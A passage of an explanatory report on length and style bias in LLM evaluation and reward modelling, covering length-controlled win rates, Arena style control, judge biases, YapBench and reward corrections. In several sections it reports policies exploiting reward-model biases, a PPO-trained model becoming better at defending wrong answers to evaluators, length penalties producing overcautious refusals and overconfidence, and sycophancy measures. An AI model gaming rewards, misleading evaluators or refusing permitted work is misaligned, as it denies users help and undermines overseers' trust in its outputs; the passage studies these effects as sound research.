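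People preferred the Quality Enhancement answers 58.9% of the time at similar lengths, but the length-controlled win rate was 49.4%, no better than the baseline's. The same instruction made the answers both longer and better, and the regression seems to have attributed too much of the gain to length.

Dubois and colleagues give two reasons for controlling length. They want a benchmark to measure content more than style, and people usually read a leaderboard as a ranking of models, not of models combined with particular prompts. If a request for more detail can add 14 points, part of the difference between two models may be something any user could change with one sentence. They acknowledge that the metric relies on a simplifying assumption, that the reader wants to compare answers as if they were equally long. This is reasonable for someone choosing a model whose answer length they can adjust,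 but less so for someone who will use its answers without adjusting their length.

### How much of DPO's gain remains at matched length

Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to check whether DPO's higher win rates came only from longer answers. They compared three sizes of Tulu 2 before and after DPO.

| Model size | Length before → after | Raw win rate before → after | Matched-length win rate before → after |
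|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

DPO improved the win rate at every size, even against references of similar length. In percentage points, 68–84% of the raw gain remained. But the matched-length win rates started higher, and a point is easier to gain at 10% than at 4%. In log-odds, the scale on which rewards add up in the Bradley–Terry formula, only 53–67% of the gain remained. On either scale, more than half of the improvement came from something other than being longer than the reference. GPT-4 gave only an overall verdict, so this could have been accuracy, tone or formatting.

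### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Human votes need a similar correction if voters also respond to length and formatting. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how Chatbot Arena's organisers added one. The site already ranked models with the Bradley–Terry formula. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k w_k z_k\Big).$$

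Here $\theta$ is each model's strength, and $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in feature $k$. The four features are the length in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headings, bold passages and lists. To calculate each $z_k$, LMSYS divides the difference by the sum of the two answers' values and then normalises the result. A gap of 20 tokens therefore matters much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02).

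LMSYS fitted the formula three times, with different features included, which separates the effect of length from that of formatting.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

Controlling for formatting hardly changed the weight on length, but controlling for length cut the weight on lists by almost three quarters. Answers with many lists tend to be long, so most of the apparent preference for lists overlapped with the preference for length. If the features are measured in standard deviations, as is usual after normalising, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises a model's chance of beating an equally strong one from 50% to 56%.

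The effect on a model's rank depends on its own style as well as on these weights.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while controlling for length moved it up only two. Length mattered more on average, but Opus's light formatting was presumably more unusual than its length.

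Unlike AlpacaEval's regression, style control uses the same weights for every model, but it shares the problem of relying on observational data. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question where a step-by-step explanation makes the answer both longer and better. Style control would attribute some of that improvement to style. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to settle such cases.

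Later versions cover more features. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for length, formatting and loading time.

The site, now called Arena, still uses style control. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, lists the style-controlled text ranking of October 28, 2026 as the default view. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the organisers found in August 2025 that style affected votes differently on answers based on web searches, so they made the uncorrected ranking the default there while they studied the difference. In May 2026 they added corrections for two other biases, which appeared when the site turned ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had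 an advantage if their developer had also made the model used earlier in the chat.

The search exception shows that weights estimated on one kind of task may not suit another. Outsiders can check this, since Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) says the ranking code and some of the votes are public.

### Newer judges do not share one length bias

AlpacaEval's correction is fitted to GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts, and other judges respond to length differently. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The study assumes that a judge with no length bias would call each pair a tie. The length score is the share of pairs where the judge chose the longer answer minus the share where it chose the shorter one. The formatting score applies the same calculation to pairs with identical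 content, with one answer in Markdown and the other in plain prose.

| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama chose the longer answer in 22 more pairs than it chose the shorter one. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer in six more pairs than the longer one, which could be chance unless it called most of the other pairs ties. The judges could also recognise missing content. On another 25 pairs, where the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

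These figures assume that the expanded answers added nothing useful, so a judge that rewarded a helpful extra example would appear biased. The formatting test is cleaner because the content was the same. Two people who judged 30 of those pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it at least 73% of the time. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, a metric that corrected only for length would leave the larger bias, towards Markdown, uncorrected.

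*Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found almost no length bias on MT-Bench. The measured bias was below 0.011 for every judge and below 0.005 for 17 of them. Its stated limitations are that it used one set of judging instructions and one way of measuring length differences, and it does not claim that the bias has disappeared. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

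A result from November 2026 seems to contradict this. The four judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* chose the longer summary about 74% of the time, even though winners were only 13–14 words longer on average. But these were ordinary drafts by different models, and the longer ones may have covered more of the article. The 74% is a correlation between length and winning, while Soumik measured the response to deliberate expansion. The results can therefore all be correct for their own data, but none of the figures can serve as a general correction for LLM judges.

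### Excess length on questions with short answers

Another approach is to measure unnecessary text directly, without a judge. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduced YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short reply. They wrote the shortest sufficient answer to each one. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The score for a prompt is

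$$\text{YapScore} = \max(0,\; \text{length of the answer} - \text{length of the shortest sufficient answer}),$$

measured in characters, leaving out formatting symbols and any separate reasoning text. The overall YapIndex is the average of the median scores in three categories: unclear messages such as "help", factual questions, and requests for one line of code.

This measure is closer to HelpSteer's idea of verbosity than a plain length count, because it accounts for what the prompt needs. It also shows that verbosity varies within a single model. The table gives the median number of extra characters for five of the 76 models tested.

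| Model | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 | 51.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 138.5 | 58.5 | 2 | 66.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 86.8 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of these models, had the lowest YapIndex of all 76. When asked for one line of code, GLM-4.7 and Grok 4 Fast gave almost nothing else. But GLM-4.7 wrote much more in reply to unclear messages, as did Grok 4 Fast in reply to factual questions.

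Borisov and colleagues also report that newer models tend to be slightly more verbose. Across 57 models, the correlation between release date and YapIndex was 0.21, so release date explains only about 4% of the variation. A correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The benchmark compares finished chatbots, so it can't show how much of any increase came from preference optimisation.

YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, because Borisov and colleagues expect almost any modern chatbot to get such easy questions right. A model that answered "Aldous Huxley" to the question about *1984* would get a perfect score of 0, because the name is as long as "George Orwell". The benchmark also counts every extra character as unnecessary. If the shortest sufficient answer to "Is 91 a prime number?" is "No", then "No, it is 7 × 13." is 15 characters too long, although many people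 would be glad to have the factors. The results don't apply to prompts that call for an explanation, but Borisov and colleagues plan to add such prompts as a control.

### Choosing a metric

| Metric | What it estimates | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | How often the judge prefers the answers as written | Content, length and style |
| Length-controlled win rate | How often the judge would prefer them at equal length | Useful detail from padding, and content from formatting |
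| AdapAlpaca | How often the judge prefers them to references of similar length | Content from formatting, and small differences in length |
| Arena with style control | How often voters would prefer a model if style were equal | Style from content that tends to come with it |
| YapBench | How much a model adds to a sufficient short answer | Right answers from wrong ones, and helpful additions from padding |

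To judge whether people will like a model as it is, a developer should start with uncorrected human votes, because users will see its full answers. A length-controlled or matched-length win rate is more useful for checking whether a training method did anything besides make answers longer. YapBench suits products where people mostly want a quick fact or a command.

None of these metrics shows by itself which attribute improved. A win rate, like a preference label, reduces everything the judge noticed to one choice, and correcting for length still leaves correctness, coherence, complexity and tone combined. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, PPO raised evaluators' approval but not correctness. A length correction could have removed any part of the gain in approval that was due to longer answers, but it took reference answers and program tests to show that the model had become better at defending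 wrong answers.

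## Attempts to remove length bias and their side effects

A length-controlled win rate adjusts the score but does not shorten the model's answers. To do that, developers have to change the training. Most of the methods they have tried make answers shorter or make rewards depend less on length. Far fewer researchers have checked how these methods affect other attributes. Lamparth and colleagues did, and found that a length penalty had made a model less accurate.

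### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

The simplest correction takes the per-token penalty from length-regularised DPO and applies it to the reward itself:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n(y)}{100},$$

where $n(y)$ is the number of tokens, so λ is the cost of every 100 tokens.

The penalty also affects any attribute correlated with length. Suppose half of the reference policy's answers contain hedges such as "I'm not certain, but", and these answers are 30 tokens longer than the rest but get the same reward. With λ and β both at 1, the answers without hedges gain a 0.3 advantage, which raises their share from 50% to 57%. The model then sounds more confident, even though the reward model did not score confidence.

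Refusals are short, so a length penalty may also favour them. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Miao and colleagues (2025), who trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using PPO with a fixed length penalty. The win rate still fell late in training, which Miao and colleagues attributed to overcautious refusals. They gave examples but did not compare the number of refusals with and without the penalty.

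Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined Park and colleagues' length-regularised DPO. On the summaries, with β at 0.05, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to 45%. With 256 answers per model, this drop is about 2.5 standard errors, although Park and colleagues had called their changes statistically insignificant. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the drop could still reflect differences between runs.

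### Two scores in one reward model

Chen and colleagues' ODIN gives each answer two scores, whose sum must predict the annotators' choices. Training pushes one score to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length score and uses the other as the reward.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, this brought the remaining score's correlation with length close to zero and reduced accuracy only slightly. At the same answer length, policies trained with ODIN also scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model. However, Chen and colleagues scored both kinds of policy against the starting model and never compared them directly.

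A reward can depend on length even when its correlation with length is zero. If answers of 100, 200 and 300 words get rewards of 1, 0 and 1, the correlation is zero but the reward depends entirely on length. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. They add that removing the correlation is not always reasonable, because length can be part of what makes an answer good. When complete answers tend to be longer, a score with no correlation to length has to undervalue completeness.

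Two other groups have rebuilt ODIN, with poor results. Bu and colleagues (2025), whose work Lamparth and colleagues summarise, found that the ODIN policy won 28% of comparisons with an ordinary PPO policy and lost 31%. The other group's policy, described below, ended up worse than the SFT model it started from. This suggests that the training run failed, so the result is weak evidence against ODIN.

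### Pairs that vary length and content separately

If length and content vary together in most preference pairs, a developer can write new pairs in which only one of them changes. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, took 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was clearly longer and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers in two ways. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for instance by cutting filler. Others kept the length but changed the content, for instance by removing details or replacing facts.

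When a reward model scored a long answer A above a short answer B, the researchers shortened A to B's length without changing its meaning. If the model then scored B higher, they concluded that A had won because of its length. They repeated this with several rewrites of each answer and called a pair biased if the winner changed in more than half of the comparisons. By this test, 47% of the pairs were biased.

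For each biased pair, they added the shortened A and the original B to the training data, with B as the winner. They also added pairs made up of an original answer and a version of the same length with worse content. This produced about 412,000 training pairs.

The labels on the shortened pairs are a weak point, because they come from the reward model's second evaluation and no person checked them. The method also assumes that A can be cut to a fraction of its length without losing meaning, which is true if A is padded but not if it is a long list of relevant facts. A classifier checked the rewrites and rejected only about 1% of them, so either GPT-4o-mini's rewrites were very accurate or the check was lenient.

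Kim and colleagues trained reward models on the new pairs, starting either from the open model OpenLLaMA-3B or from an existing reward model based on it, and then ran PPO with each one. The "short winner" column below shows how often the reward model scored the shorter answer higher on Chatbot Arena pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer. The win rates are against Llama 2 7B Chat on AlpacaEval.

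| Reward model | RewardBench | Short winner | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 25.7% | 17.0% | 2,061 |
| Existing reward model | 48.6% | 24.9% | 28.5% | 19.0% | 2,048 |
| ODIN, rebuilt | 49.6% | 46.3% | 11.3% | 12.2% | 1,026 |
| New pairs, from OpenLLaMA | 48.6% | 50.8% | 30.7% | 36.1% | 1,072 |
| New pairs, from existing reward model | 50.6% | 49.3% | 32.6% | 37.2% | 1,118 |

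The new pairs nearly halved the length of the policy's answers and doubled its length-controlled win rate. The raw win rate rose by only 2 to 4 points, which is close to the margin of error. Shorter answers alone don't explain these results, since the ODIN policy's answers were just as short and lost far more often.

The reward models' own scores are harder to interpret. On pairs where people preferred the short answer, the models' agreement rose from 25% to about 50%, which is chance level. The models no longer favoured long answers, but they had not learned what made people prefer the short ones. All of them also scored close to chance on RewardBench. Surprisingly, these weak reward models still produced a much better policy, and the result needs repeating with a stronger model. Lamparth and colleagues add that a test in which the short answer always wins can't detect a reward model that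 now favours short answers too much.

### Teaching the model to follow length requests

Cai and colleagues wanted the reward model to use length when the user asks for a particular length and to ignore it otherwise. They first showed that ordinary reward models made little use of the prompt. They trained several on OpenAssistant, then replaced each test prompt with the words "empty prompt" or with a prompt from another conversation. Nearly all the models still picked the annotators' choice more than 60% of the time, and over 85% of their choices stayed the same. The annotators had preferred the longer answer in 59.8% of the test pairs, so always choosing the longer answer would have done about as well.

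When two answers both suited the question but only one met an explicit length limit such as "150 words or less", the same models chose correctly about half the time, no better than chance. Training directly on such pairs quickly fixed this, but the models' ability to judge content improved at first and then got worse.

Response-conditioned modelling, the method Cai and colleagues propose, keeps the answer fixed and changes the prompt. Take the question of whether 91 is prime, and suppose an annotator preferred the long answer with the trial divisions. The researchers add "Answer in 20 words or less" to the question. The long answer breaks this limit, so it should get a higher reward for the original question than for the new one. The rejected answer, "No, it is 7 × 13", meets the limit, so it should get a higher reward for the new question than for the original. With equal weight on both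 comparisons, the loss is

$$-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x^-,y_w)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(r(x^+,y_l)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $x^-$ is the prompt with a limit that the preferred answer $y_w$ breaks, and $x^+$ is the prompt with a limit that the rejected answer $y_l$ meets.

Each comparison has the same answer on both sides, so a general bonus for long answers cancels out and can't help the reward model fit the labels. The answer's quality also cancels out, so a model could satisfy both comparisons by checking whether the answer meets the length limit, without learning that $y_w$ is better than $y_l$. Training still raises the preferred answer's reward for the original question and lowers the rejected answer's, which may be how the model learns about content. Cai and colleagues report that the method improved both preference modelling and adherence to length requests. They also built a version for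 DPO.

### When a question needs a long answer

Most prompts don't mention length, but some still need a long answer, and a correction that treats all prompts alike can be too strong for those. Bu and colleagues tested this on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer. According to Lamparth and colleagues, ODIN and data balancing each more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on those prompts. Data balancing, Singhal and colleagues' method, removes pairs until length no longer predicts the winner.

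Bu and colleagues instead keep ODIN's length score and multiply it by a weight that the model learns for each prompt. Length can then matter much more when someone asks for an essay than when they ask for a date. They ran PPO on WebGPT questions with each reward model and had GPT-4o compare the answers with those from ordinary PPO, which averaged 261 tokens.

| Correction | Wins | Losses | Length (tokens) |
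|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 25% | 45% | 125 |
| ODIN | 28% | 31% | 206 |
| Weight adjusted to the prompt | 37% | 28% | 228 |

The adjusted weight did best and shortened answers the least. The ranking could partly reflect the judge favouring longer answers, but ordinary PPO produced the longest answers and lost to the adjusted version. Each figure comes from one run, without error estimates.

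The weight has to come from the same preference labels that produce the length bias. If annotators reward padding on a certain kind of question, the model will learn that such questions need long answers. An explicit length request avoids this problem because the user has said how much text they want.

Correcting the data can also affect prompts that have nothing to do with length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), who reweighted preference pairs to make a reward model less sensitive to style. Its accuracy on the easy part of a test of harmless requests fell by 44 points. The reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal, so the reward model began to favour refusals.

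### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of side effect reward bias substitution, where a developer removes one bias from the reward and the policy starts to exploit another that correlates with it. They tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracting the penalty in the formula above. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each setting, changing only the random seed between them. Each run lasted 600 steps with β set to 0.02.

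The researchers then tested the models on questions unrelated to the training prompts. TriviaQA asks for short factual answers, and the model also had to state the probability that its answer was right. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test. The discrimination row shows the chance that the model gave a correct answer higher confidence than an incorrect one, and a value of 0.5 means its confidence did not help tell them apart. The last row shows how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user questioned it, which is a form of sycophancy.

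| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Abandoned correct answers | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

With the stronger penalty, the models answered fewer factual questions correctly and were more confident in their answers. Without a penalty, training changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty must have caused both changes. MMLU scores stayed the same, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have seen shorter answers but missed both side effects. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

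Lamparth and colleagues base their explanation on earlier findings that reward models give higher scores to answers that express more confidence. Hedges use up tokens, so the length penalty also favours dropping them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The researchers did not measure whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty, or whether the models refused more questions.

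Accuracy also fell much more than confidence rose. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase. Fewer hedges could explain the rise in confidence, but not the fall in accuracy. The result is better evidence that a length penalty can reduce accuracy than that confidence replaced length.

Some of the four models trained at λ = 8 seem to have lost far more accuracy than others. The 95% confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 0.29 to 0.52, whereas sampling error alone, with 1,000 questions per model, would give roughly 3 points either way.

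The effect on accuracy also depends on the strength of the penalty. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the fall in accuracy was within the margin of error. Accuracy clearly fell at λ = 8, which made answers 11% shorter than the original model's. A developer who only wants to stop answers from growing may not see this loss of accuracy.

These results come from one small policy model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and a single LLM judge graded the TriviaQA answers. Other reward models might push a policy towards different attributes. Skywork-Llama-8B also has many other biases that a policy could exploit. In an audit that Lamparth and colleagues cite, it gave higher rewards to answers with triple spaces between words and to answers with a made-up quotation from an official.

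### Why a test on fixed answers can miss the damage

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. In the proof, they keep the reward model, the correction and the test data the same and change only the reference policy.

The example has three attributes, each with a variance of 1. Users care only about quality, but the reward model adds up quality, length and a second unwanted attribute, such as overconfidence. The three are unrelated in the test data. The correction removes length from the reward. The covariance formula for normally distributed attributes shows that this changes the average of every other attribute by −ρ/β, where ρ is that attribute's correlation with length under the reference policy. The table shows four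 reference policies, with β = 1.

| Correlation of length with overconfidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in overconfidence | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Removing the length bonus improves a model's answers if the long ones are mostly padded, but makes them worse if the long ones are the thorough ones. The test data are identical in all four cases, so every score computed from them is too, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer.

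Lamparth and colleagues count the third row as bias substitution, although overconfidence falls there. Their definition includes any change in another unwanted attribute, in either direction, so a correction that happened to reduce sycophancy would count too. The proof doesn't depend on counting decreases, because changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 would make overconfidence rise, and the rise would still not appear in the test data.

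The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, not that they usually do. The paper discusses an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) in which ten reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results. Lamparth and colleagues also accept that a developer can avoid the problem by sampling the test answers from the reference policy and reweighting them, unless training favours answers too rare to appear in the sample.

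### Two published corrections re-tested

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for the same gap in existing methods. Post-hoc calibration, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of reward against length across many prompts and subtracts it from the reward. Fein and colleagues' method compares the reward model's internal activations on long and short answers to the same prompt, finds the direction in which they differ and removes it. Lamparth and colleagues applied both methods to five reward models, used each corrected model to select the best of 64 answers, and compared its selections with those of the uncorrected version.

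On AlpacaEval, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the answers to all prompts were combined. But within single prompts, where best-of-N selection takes place, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table gives the within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rates against answers selected using the uncorrected reward model.

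| Reward model | Correlation before | After calibration | After Fein's method | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, Fein's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

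On AlpacaEval, calibration turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, it had the opposite effect, and all five reward models ended up favouring longer solutions. Differences between prompts probably explain both results. If AlpacaEval prompts that call for long answers also tend to get high rewards, the fitted curve is too steep, and subtracting it penalises length within each prompt. Hard mathematics problems get long solutions and low rewards, so the curve slopes downward and subtracting it adds a bonus for length.

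The effect on the chosen answers was mostly small. Calibration's win rates were all within 2 points of 50%, and it noticeably lowered GSM8K accuracy for only one reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 71.5% to 67.9%. The largest loss on AlpacaEval came when Fein's method almost completely removed the same model's slight preference for short answers.

The comparison also favours Fein's method because both the method and the test work within prompts. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers, and they ran calibration at one setting rather than tuning it for each reward model. Huang and colleagues had reported gains in all their own tests, including higher length-controlled win rates after DPO.

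### What published studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the re-tests above. Another twelve reported better answers after training but did not measure enough other attributes to rule out a new bias. The remaining thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

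The survey shows that researchers have rarely looked for side effects and that the published evidence can't rule them out. Many of the twelve corrections may still have worked exactly as their developers say.

The researchers analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might encourage this kind of sycophancy. But when the models gave a simple verdict on who was at fault, the verdict was not reliably related to answer length. Sycophancy also did not clearly rise in the GRPO runs.

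### Measuring several attributes after training

Lamparth and colleagues propose testing the policy's own answers. They recommend that developers train a policy with the corrected reward, or at least run best-of-N with it, and compare the answers with those produced using the uncorrected reward. The comparison should cover quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. Developers should repeat it with two reference policies from different model families, because the theorem shows how much can depend on the choice of reference policy. They should also report how much the correction changed the spread of the rewards, since a smaller spread has the same effect as a larger β.

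If quality falls, they suggest trying weaker versions of the correction. If quality improves at half strength, the original correction was too strong. If every version lowers quality, length was probably a useful signal of quality, and the developer needs a different correction.

This is good advice, because in the GRPO experiment the damage appeared only in the trained models' answers to factual questions. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that these measurements are enough to sort corrections into successes and failures, but they define success and failure by the same measurements, so the proof is less impressive than it sounds. The proof also assumes that the developer can measure true quality, and anyone who could do that reliably would have little need for a reward model. In practice, developers have to choose a stand-in for quality, and TriviaQA and MMLU gave opposite impressions of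 the same models.

Checking more attributes also produces more false alarms. With ten unrelated attributes and a 5% false-positive rate for each, a correction that changes none of them has about a 40% chance of appearing to change at least one. Lamparth and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real problem. Averages can also hide changes. If a correction made half the answers much longer and the other half much shorter, the average length could stay the same.

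A result that shows no side effects covers only the attributes on the list, as the researchers acknowledge. Their minimum list leaves out coherence and complexity, two of the five attributes that HelpSteer's annotators rated. A policy could save tokens by dropping the sentences that connect its steps, or by replacing explanations with technical terms, and its length, confidence and sycophancy scores would not show it.
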